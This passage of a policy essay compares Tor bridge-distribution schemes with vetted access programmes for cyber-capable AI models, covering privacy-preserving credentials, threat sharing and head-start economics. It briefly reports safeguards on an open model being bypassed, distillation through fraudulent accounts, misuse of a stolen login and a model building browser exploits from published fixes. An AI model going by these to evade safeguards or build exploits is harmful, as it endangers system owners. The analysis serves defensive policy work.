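The companies do have a channel for warnings. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that members of this industry body, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed in March 2025. It covers information about vulnerabilities in the models, threats to them, and capabilities of concern. Threat information can include "potential threat actors", so a company could presumably use it to warn others about a removed customer. But the forum defines these threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access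 to a model or to manipulate it, which doesn't clearly cover an approved customer who misuses authorised access. None of the three categories is a shared list of removed users.

The members have so far produced mostly technical material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says they have used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts in cyber and biology. The forum also plans to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership. In a later brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, and recommended learning from cybersecurity, where firms have more experience exchanging information about attackers.

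A shared list of names would spread mistakes as well as warnings. If a company passed on all 29 flagged users from the example, 20 honest people could have trouble getting access anywhere. If it waited for its reviewers to finish, it would pass on eight impostors and one honest user. Companies should share only confirmed cases and include the evidence, so the recipient can decide for itself.

They can share some evidence much earlier. A forged certificate, or a payment card that links several false applications, is useful to other companies before anyone knows who is behind it. Sharing it also puts honest people at less risk than sharing a name, although a stolen card or copied certificate may belong to an innocent person.

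When a company passes on a person's name, it should normally tell that person, unless doing so would spoil a criminal investigation. Otherwise an honest tester might be rejected repeatedly without explanation and not know which company made the original mistake.

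## Protecting the privacy of honest users

The records that help a programme catch impostors also put its honest users at risk, because a thief or a government may obtain those records. Bridge designers have worked hard to avoid keeping them, while AI companies mostly collect them.

### What a distributor's records give away

Wang and colleagues pointed out that a list of who received which bridge weakens Tor's anonymity, even if nobody has tampered with the bridge. An adversary who traces activity to a bridge can use the list to look up the few people who know its address. In the rBridge simulation, tracing a user to one bridge would narrow the search to about 15 people. Tracing the same user to a second bridge would usually identify them, because there is only a 13% chance that any of the other 14 also knows that bridge.

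A record of who invited whom also reveals who people's friends are. Salmon's server has to keep this record so that it can put friends on the same proxies. Its designers argued that this added little risk because governments can already learn far more about friendships from social networks. They estimated that the record would hold fewer than 1% of the links among the same people on Facebook.

The number of links seems the wrong measure, because a Facebook link shows only that two people know each other, while a stolen invitation record would be what Tulloch and Goldberg call "clear evidence of individuals working together to evade censorship". Salmon scrambles users' Facebook profile URLs with a hash, a one-way function, but an intruder with a list of suspects can hash their profile URLs and look for matches.

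Dingledine (2020), in *Plans for BridgeDB's future*, also asked whether to believe the designers' argument. He considered adding fake invitations, so that any recorded link had a 50% chance of being false, but saw that this would conflict with Salmon's practice of grouping newcomers with the people who invited them.

### Letting users keep their own records

A bridge distributor may still be able to identify users after replacing their names with pseudonyms. Wang and colleagues describe a user who has received ten bridges, two of which secretly cooperate with the distributor. Both can see who connects to them. Because few other users know both, the distributor can work out which pseudonym belongs to that person and look up the other eight bridges.

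rBridge therefore prevents the distributor from learning which bridges it hands out. It uses oblivious transfer, a procedure in which the distributor offers a shuffled list of addresses and the user can read only one, while the distributor can't tell which.

Users then have to keep their own record of their bridges and credits, so they could cheat. To prevent this, the distributor signs each entry in a sealed form that it can't read and the user can't alter. When users want a new bridge, they provide a zero-knowledge proof that their sealed record contains enough credits. They also name the blocked bridge they are replacing, since the distributor could guess it from the timing anyway, but the distributor can't link the request to any earlier one.

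This was slow. With 1,000 bridges available, each request for a new one took the distributor's computer 17.6 seconds and the user's 5.4 seconds, and transferred 340 kilobytes. Wang and colleagues considered this acceptable because users needed a new bridge only every 133 days on average. But if a censor blocked many bridges at once, a distributor handling one request at a time would need about two days to serve 10,000 people.

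*HYPHAE* (Lovecruft and de Valence, 2017) proposed a simpler kind of credential for cases where the same server issues and checks it. It also dropped the oblivious transfer. The paper remained a provisional draft, and lovecruft's announcement said it did not yet contain implementation results. The underlying cryptography has since been used more widely. *Probe Security Without Identification*, from the internet censorship measurement project OONI, lists private groups in the messaging app Signal among the applications of this cryptography.

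### One Lox transaction

Lox uses the same family of credentials. Suppose a user wants to move from level 2 to level 3, which requires a wait of 28 days. Their credential has six attributes:

| Attribute | What the server sees | Value in the new credential |
|---|---|---|
| ID, a random number | The number | A new number, hidden from the server |
| Date of the last level change | Only proof that it was at least 28 days ago | Today |
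| Trust level | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Bucket of bridges, with its key | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Invitations left | Nothing | Four |
| Past blockages | Only proof that there are few enough | Unchanged |

The user also has to show that their bridges still work, without revealing which bridges they are. Each day the server puts a dated certificate inside the encrypted entry of every bucket that isn't blocked. The user downloads the list of entries over Tor and decrypts their own to get the certificate. They then prove that the certificate and their credential contain the same bucket, while keeping the bucket hidden.

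The server checks the proofs and looks for the ID in its list of used numbers. If the ID is there, the credential has already been used, and the server refuses the request. Otherwise, it adds the ID to the list and issues the new credential. The user and the server each contribute a random part of the new ID, so the user can't choose it and the server can't see it. When the user next reveals an ID, the server won't have seen it before, so it can't tell that this is the same person.

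Tulloch and Goldberg measured these steps with 3,600 bridges, using one core of a server processor. Moving up a level took about 34 milliseconds of computing, roughly half of it on the user's side, and about 4 kilobytes of data. The full list of encrypted buckets is 1.4 megabytes.

The first promotion, from level 0 to level 1, uses the most resources. The server takes 364 milliseconds to process it and sends the user 378 kilobytes. The user's bucket is hidden from the server, so the server has to prepare an encrypted entry for every bucket that might be eligible. Even so, Tulloch and Goldberg calculated that one processor core could support millions of users.

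The server's operator can still see when somebody moves up and to which level, so if only one person joined on a given day, the operator may be able to guess who it is. The operator could also track people by secretly using a different signing key for each of them, so Lox needs the server to publish its keys where every user can check them.

This privacy makes it harder to contain impostors. Because Lox has no record of who invited whom, it can't separate groups of friends after a block the way Salmon can.

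### What G-Lox's second server adds

Lox also can't respond to a problem that affects only one group of users. If a censor in one country starts blocking one kind of disguise for Tor traffic, the server can't move the affected users to another kind, because it has no record of who they are.

In *G-Lox*, Chen and Hopper (2026) address this by giving everyone who joined from the same invitation a hidden group label, on the assumption that these people mostly live in the same region. When a user reports a blocked bridge, the user's software splits the label into two shares, each of which looks random on its own, and sends one to each of two servers. For example, it shares a 0 by giving both servers the same random bit, and a 1 by giving one server a random bit and the other the opposite bit.

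The servers then use two-party computation, which lets them calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. They find the group's record, count the report and check whether enough members have complained, but neither server learns which group it is. If enough have, the servers choose a new bridge for the group, possibly with a different disguise, and encrypt the answer so that only the user can read it.

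In Chen and Hopper's benchmark, with 1,024 group records, a round of requests took about 265 milliseconds, compared with 20 for Lox. The user sent and received about half as much data as with Lox. The comparison is rough because the two systems don't do exactly the same work, but a quarter of a second is a small delay for someone who rarely needs a new bridge.

It is less clear how much better G-Lox resists censors than Lox does. In Chen and Hopper's main simulation, Sybil accounts made up 20% of users, and the censor used each blocked bridge to discover others. After 30 days, 76% of honest requests led to a working connection under G-Lox, compared with 39% under Lox. Under a "learn and burn" attack, the figures were 38% and 23%, while a simplified version of Salmon reached 53%. The simulated G-Lox gave reports from Sybil accounts only 15% of the normal weight and moved a group only if at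 least one honest user had complained. A real server would need some way to distinguish Sybil reports from honest ones.

The privacy guarantee fails if the two servers pool their data, so they would need separate operators that users trust not to cooperate. For Tor, that would mean finding a second organisation to run half of the system.

### What AI companies hold

Unlike Tor, AI programmes require applicants to prove who they are. Anthropic's cyber programme also normally requires data retention, so the company has both a user's name and a record of their work. Most of its users have good reasons to worry about that record leaking, even though they don't risk prison.

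A security team's conversations with a model may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anyone who stole the logs of a project like Glasswing could get a large collection of checked and explained ways to break into other people's systems.

Penetration testers also have duties to their clients. A tester's requests may include a bank's source code or network map, and the contract may forbid sharing either. If the AI company keeps the requests, the tester has given the client's secrets to a third party the client may never have approved.

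The list of approved users is valuable even without the logs, because an attacker could use it to choose whose account to steal. In the reported misuse of Mythos Preview, one contractor's login was enough. A foreign intelligence service could also use the list to choose people to bribe.

A promise to delete data doesn't fully remove these risks. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the New York Times's copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI, in which a US federal court ordered the preservation of chat logs that "would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. A lawsuit that involves neither a testing firm nor its client could likewise keep the client's secrets from being deleted.

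### Exemptions and customer-controlled storage

Organisations that Anthropic has exempted from retention can use the exemption only for internal work, not for products they offer to clients. This is presumably because Anthropic can check the users of those products less directly.

If the company exempts a user from data retention, a classifier can still examine each request as the model processes it, but the company can't look back at past requests after a victim reports an attack. An impostor would therefore value an exemption even more than an honest bank would, so applications for one deserve a stricter check than applications for ordinary membership. Reviewers could ask for the law or contract that rules out retention, and confirm it with the regulator or client concerned.

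Customer-controlled storage, which Anthropic plans to offer, would be better than an exemption for most honest firms. A thief who broke into Anthropic would no longer get everyone's logs at once, and investigators could still ask a firm for its logs. But an impostor could delete the incriminating parts of its logs before handing them over.

Anthropic could make such deletions visible by storing a hash of each record when the model produces it. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but it no longer matches if somebody changes the record, and a hash without a record shows that something is missing. This wouldn't recover the lost evidence, but it would give Anthropic a clear reason to suspend a customer who couldn't produce a record. An honest firm with proper backups would rarely fail to produce one.

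### Proving a vetted status without giving a name

In principle, a vetting body could check a penetration tester once and issue an anonymous credential marked "approved for red-team work until June". The tester could then prove this approval to an AI company without revealing their name or employer.

Several recent proposals contain parts of such a system, though their main concerns are payment, limits on use and age checks:

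- Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose that users deposit money once and then make many calls to a model that the provider can't link to each other. Each call reserves a maximum price, and the user gets back what the call didn't need.
- Chainbound's *Private API Credits* uses blind signatures for a similar purpose. The provider signs a token without seeing it, so it can later recognise the token as valid but can't tell who bought it.
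- *STAR* (2026) uses trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into, to limit how many requests each user makes without tracking them. Its examples include AI services that handle questions about health.
- Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) separates the step in which a customer obtains a credential from the step in which someone uses it. Persona can bill for each check without learning which customer's credential it was.

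The vetting itself could also become more private. In *πCreds* (2026), a language model running inside trusted hardware reads a person's documents and certifies a claim based on them. A small testing firm could use this to prove that it had a client contract from the past year without showing the contract to the AI company. However, *πCreds* warns that people may choose or arrange their sources to get credentials that are technically correct but misleading. For example, a front company with one genuine client would pass without a reviewer phoning that client.

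Users may also be identifiable even when their names are hidden. In a reply to *ZK API Usage Credits*, omarespejel, a former machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, points out that a server sees the length of each answer and the delay before it starts, which may be enough to group one user's requests together. According to another reply, the deposit is a public transaction, so observers may learn who is paying for private AI before the first request. The requests can reveal even more. For example, a tester who pastes in a hospital's network map reveals the client, and probably the tester's firm as well.

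Monitoring conflicts more deeply with privacy because it requires the company to see the content of requests and link them together. If the company couldn't link them, it would miss an attack split into harmless-looking requests. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, lists calls without a user identifier as a fault, partly because they make patterns of misuse harder to detect. Crapis and Buterin's scheme would deliberately prevent the company from linking requests.

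With a Lox-style credential, the company could still end a malicious user's access without identifying them. Each credential works only once, so the company could refuse to issue the next one whenever a request was clearly malicious. But this works only if the company notices immediately. If a hospital reports an attack two months later, the company can find the request in its logs but can't tell which current credential belongs to the person who made it.

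A lasting pseudonym would suit AI companies better. The vetting body would know the tester's name but never see their requests. The AI company would see all the requests under one pseudonym, so it could study the account's history and close the account. Another AI company would see a different pseudonym for the same person. OONI worked with Goldberg and Tulloch to develop a credential system with similar features for volunteers who upload censorship measurements. It gives each volunteer pseudonyms that depend on the network they are using.

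If the AI company confirmed serious misuse, it could send the evidence to the vetting body, which would then release the user's name. As with G-Lox's two servers, this arrangement protects users only while the two organisations stay independent. The vetting body's list would still be worth stealing, though it would contain no vulnerabilities or client secrets.

The arrangement would be most useful in a tier like Defense Access, where thousands of people may be doing similar work. It would do little to protect privacy in Specialized Access. When only a few organisations have permission to test power grids, a request about a particular grid reveals which organisation sent it, even if the credential does not.

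## Judging whether rationing is worth its cost

Vetting takes up honest users' time, reduces their privacy, and keeps some of them out. This burden is pointless if impostors can easily get the same thing elsewhere, which is why Douglas and colleagues called proxy distribution "not an interesting question" when a censor can recognise proxy traffic.

### Finding bridges without asking for them

Real censors do look for proxies directly. In traffic analysis, the censor studies features such as the size, timing and destination of connections that cross its network, without decrypting them. In active probing, it connects to a suspicious server and checks whether the server responds like a proxy. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (Chen, Bocovich and colleagues, 2026) cites an internet-wide scan that found 86% of Tor's hidden bridges by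 trying only two ports, the numbered channels on which a server accepts connections. Later disguises such as obfs4 resist probing, but researchers have found ways to recognise some probe-resistant proxies.

Fares and colleagues tested what happens to careful distribution when the censor has such abilities. They started from the model by Nasr and colleagues, which matches users to proxies by score, and simulated four kinds of censor:

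- The aggressive censor blocks every proxy as soon as one of its agents receives it.
- The "optimal" censor, taken from the original model, weighs the users it could cut off now against the damage to its agents' standing.
- The zig-zag censor starts with the proxies its agents know, watches who connects to them, and then looks for other proxies those people use. It repeats this until it has mapped much of the system.
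- The profiling censor has no agents. It counts how many connections to each foreign server look like proxy traffic and blocks any server that passes a threshold.

Three of the four distributors used the matching method with different scoring rules, one of them designed to counter the zig-zag attack. The fourth imitated Snowflake, a Tor system in which volunteers turn their browsers or phones into short-lived proxies. A central broker pairs each user with an available proxy without trying to judge who the user is.

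Fares and colleagues ran each simulation for 360 steps and repeated every setting five times. They measured how many users could connect, how many proxies stayed unblocked, how long users waited for a replacement, and how long each proxy lasted.

| Distributor | Censor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Zig-zag, watching for two steps | About half of users could connect |
| Matching | Zig-zag, watching for four or six steps | Almost nobody could connect |
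| Matching | Profiling | 1% to 3% could connect 30 steps after profiling began |
| Snowflake | Zig-zag | Over 95% reachable after 360 steps |
| Snowflake | Profiling | Of users who had to wait, 94% got a proxy within two steps |

The zig-zag censor succeeded, but even with the best traffic classifier it eventually blocked about half of the innocent servers in the simulation. Profiling was much more precise, even with the worst classifier, which missed 10% of proxy connections and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent ones. When the censor required 15 detections within five steps before blocking a server, it cut off nearly all users and left 96% of innocent servers unblocked.

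Snowflake also did well against censors that relied only on agents. Few users had to wait, and over 90% of those who did got a proxy at the next step. The "optimal" censor blocked fewer users than the aggressive one. The supply of proxies mattered more than either censor. More users went without a connection when there was no censorship but proxies arrived only as fast as users than when either censor was active and proxies arrived 25% faster than users.

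The comparison partly reflects a difference in supply. After the opening period, the matching distributors received 0.75 new proxies for every ten new users, while Snowflake received at least ten. Each of the matching distributors' proxies could serve 40 people, so they had plenty of capacity but few addresses. The simulations show that clever matching can't make up for a shortage of addresses once the censor can analyse traffic, but they don't show that Snowflake would still win with the same number of addresses.

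Results for one censor may not carry over to several. Fares and colleagues also split users between two censored networks, and the distributor learned of a block only when both censors had blocked the same proxy. With two "optimal" censors of equal size, the 90th-percentile wait was 27 steps in one network and 22 in the other. When a zig-zag censor replaced one of them, the waits fell to one and four steps. The researchers did not test Lox or rBridge.

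### How Snowflake fared against a real search

Chen and colleagues tested the live Snowflake system for 48 days in May and June 2025. Their two modified clients repeatedly asked the broker for a proxy and recorded which network the proxy was on, without completing the connection. The researchers stopped early when a shutdown in Iran sharply increased demand.

The two clients found 21,443 proxy addresses. The number of new addresses per 1,000 answers fell from 67 in the first week to 18 in the last. On average, a list frozen on one day covered 79% of the proxies seen the next day, but only about 65% two weeks later. By the end, a censor that blocked every address it had seen would have forced users to make about 25 extra attempts. At one attempt every three seconds, the interval in the researchers' simulations, that takes a little over a minute.

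Blocking whole networks was far more effective. Over 80% of the proxies were on home and mobile internet providers, many of them in Germany. A censor could stop 30% of the proxies by blocking the 1% of networks that appeared most often. This would affect none of the 100 most popular websites and only about 2.5% of the top million. If the censor blocked every network where it had ever seen a proxy, users would need between 1,300 and 3,000 extra attempts, which takes one to two and a half hours. Chen and colleagues counted only websites, so they may have underestimated how much a censor would lose by cutting its citizens off from foreign home connections.

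They also simulated a stronger attack, in which 32 malicious clients each asked for a proxy every second and the censor blocked whatever they found. The clients saw 95% of all proxies within 30 days. The effect on users depended mostly on turnover:

| Proxies replaced per hour | Requests that failed at first | Median retries after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 99.8% | 14 |
| 2.7% (normal) | 86% | 3 |
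| 10.8% | 31% | 1 |

These results mostly qualify the optimistic ones rather than contradict them. Fares and colleagues limited the censor to a fixed share of users and didn't let it block whole networks. They also note that real censors have caused Snowflake outages by blocking its traffic instead of its proxies. Rapid replacement works well against a censor that blocks individual addresses, but poorly against one willing to block the networks behind them.

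### Replacing bridges faster than the censor blocks them

Tor's founders originally hoped to recruit so many bridges that a censor couldn't learn them all. In *Strategies for getting more bridge addresses*, Dingledine (2011) called this the wrong goal and argued that new addresses needed to appear faster than the censor could block them. He proposed, among other things, borrowing spare blocks of addresses from internet providers and letting volunteers run a proxy in a web page, an idea close to Snowflake.

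If volunteers add *a* bridges a day and the censor blocks *b*, the stock changes by *a* − *b* each day. A stock of 1,000 bridges that gains five a day and loses 20 lasts about 67 days. If it gains 25 a day instead, it keeps growing. Careful distribution lowers *b*, but the stock still runs out if *b* stays above *a*.

Once attackers obtain an AI capability, the company can't replace it with a new one, as Tor can with a discovered bridge. The closest equivalent is to fix the flaws attackers could exploit. Restricting a model gives defenders a period when they can use it and most attackers can't. If they don't find and fix flaws in that time, the restriction only postpones the harm.

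Suppose attackers get an equivalent model L days after the restricted release. A defender benefits fully if

w + r + d < L,

where w is the wait for access, r is the time needed to find and repair the flaws, and d is the time until users install the repairs. Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, and Anthropic announced on 29 September that comparable models had arrived, which makes L about 175 days. If r is 90 days and d is 60, an original partner would have finished 25 days early. A partner that joined in the June expansion had already lost 56 days and would have finished 31 days late. A slow but accurate screening process can therefore use up much of the time it was meant to buy.

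### Other ways to get the capability

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. At least some companies had such models sooner than that. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* already grouped OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview as two models that had made exceptional jumps in April.

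The warning about safeguards also came true early. In August, the Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers after downloading its weights (the numbers that make it work). On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. This was less than four months after Anthropic's forecast, which gave December as the earliest date, though one open model isn't yet the "many" companies Anthropic had predicted.

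Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so an outside measurement is useful. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on its index of cyber capabilities, slightly behind GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that, in Zhipu's own results, GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on one test of finding flaws but did worse on other security tests.

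Estimates of the general lag vary with the method. In July 2026, AISI put the lag in cyber at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model only 93 days behind in general capability on 3 December, but it may not have been as close in cyber. For cyber, six months seems a reasonable planning figure, and three a sensible pessimistic one.

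Open models are also cheap to run. AISI calculated that a long attack on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Copying a model by training on its outputs could shorten the lag, but it isn't clear how much it helps. The fraudulent accounts that collected Claude's answers had this purpose. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* explains that a stronger model's outputs don't always improve the model trained on them, and that copying may not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to establish how much copying contributes to the threat before they add restrictions. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, no ban would be enforceable,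 because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

This matters for vetted programmes because their members can collect answers that ordinary customers can't. A company that wanted to train a model to write exploits would learn more from one Red Team account than from thousands of accounts whose requests were refused. Unusually large and varied requests from such an account therefore deserve review, even when each one looks like permitted work.

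The fastest route would be to steal the model's weights. The thief would have the exact model immediately and could remove its safeguards. Screening applicants would not prevent this, so the company might achieve more by spending money on protecting the weights than on stricter screening. The reported misuse of Mythos Preview was less serious in this respect, because the outsiders used a login that Anthropic could shut off.

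These routes make restrictions on older capabilities less valuable but don't make all restrictions pointless. By October, Epoch AI had scored Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 171, well above GLM-5.3. A programme that gives defenders each new model first can renew their head start with every release, much as new bridges replace blocked ones. It gains little by continuing to restrict capabilities that an open model already has.

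### Whether defenders used the time

Defenders used the head start to search for flaws, and the Glasswing partners found 10,000 serious ones. The record on repair is less encouraging. In an experiment described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that the developers had published but that hadn't yet reached users. The attacks were web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer.

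Attackers can therefore learn where to look from a published fix, and users may be worse off than before until the update reaches them. Defenders who find many flaws but deliver updates slowly could give attackers a list of flaws to exploit. The same method failed against Chrome, so the danger varies, but the experimenters thought a stronger model or better prompting might succeed.

Some people doubt that the head start was needed. Shortly before a wave of serious flaws that commentators called "Black October", Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, with little public sign of disaster. At the end of October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but was nervous and no longer sure that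 "fine" was the right word.

However, GLM-5.3 appeared after defenders had spent more than four months repairing software with Mythos Preview. That head start may partly explain the calm September, which therefore doesn't show what would have happened in April. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November is another reason not to be complacent, although those attacks used only known weaknesses.

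Open models help defenders as well. Zhipu said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. A critic quoted there replied that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Both points seem right, which suggests that equal access favours whichever side can act faster.

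### A worked comparison

How many defenders a programme should admit depends on the balance between the harm that impostors do during the head start and the harm to defenders who miss it. The following example uses invented but plausible numbers:

- There are 10,000 organisations with serious flaws in their systems. With the model, each needs four months to find the flaws, fix them and install the updates. After that it is safe.
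- An open equivalent appears after six months, and every organisation that was shut out starts its repairs then.
- An unrepaired organisation has a 0.1% chance of a serious break-in each month from attackers without the model, and 1% once attackers in general have it.
- A small programme admits 1,000 organisations and no impostors. A broad one admits 8,000 and some impostors, who raise the monthly risk to 0.15%.

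| Policy | Break-ins in the first six months | Break-ins afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release at once | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Small programme | 58 | 360 | 418 |
| Broad programme | 66 | 80 | 146 |
| Broad programme, three months late | 75 | 160 | 235 |

The small programme looks excellent for six months and then does slightly worse than releasing the model to everyone. It keeps out every impostor, but 9,000 organisations are no better prepared when the open model arrives, and ordinary attackers have had six more months to exploit those organisations' flaws. The broad programme does far better despite admitting impostors. The impostors would have to raise the monthly risk to about 0.7%, seven times the ordinary level, before the programme did as badly as public release.

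The number of break-ins also depends on timing. Taking three months to admit the 8,000 organisations adds 89 break-ins. If the open model appeared after three months instead of six, break-ins under the prompt, broad programme would rise from 146 to 205.

The example is unfair to small programmes in assuming that each organisation repairs only its own systems. If the 1,000 members maintain software that half of the excluded organisations depend on, and their fixes protect those organisations by the end of the fourth month, the small programme's total falls from 418 to 229. This strongly supports Anthropic's decision to begin with the makers of widely used software, but it is a much weaker argument for keeping out a hospital's own security team, which still has to fix its local systems.

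The example also treats every break-in as equally bad. If one impostor could cause a disaster with a capability, the small programme might be right despite its higher total, so a company should make this calculation separately for each capability.

In biology, defenders can make less use of a head start, because developing a vaccine or improving DNA order screening may outlast the model's lead. AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other capabilities, so the six-month lag may not apply in biology either. A long restriction can still be worthwhile if no open tool offers the same help, because each month without an attack has value even if nobody uses it to prepare. Once such a tool exists, strict vetting mainly burdens the researchers who obey the rules.

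A company could make that judgement regularly by testing the best open models, with their safeguards removed, on the tasks it restricts. If an open model does a task about as well and as cheaply as the company's own model, the company should relax the restriction on that task. If the open model fails, as GLM-5.3 did on Chrome, the company still has a lead to protect. While that lead lasts, it should admit more of the people who can fix the flaws its own model finds.
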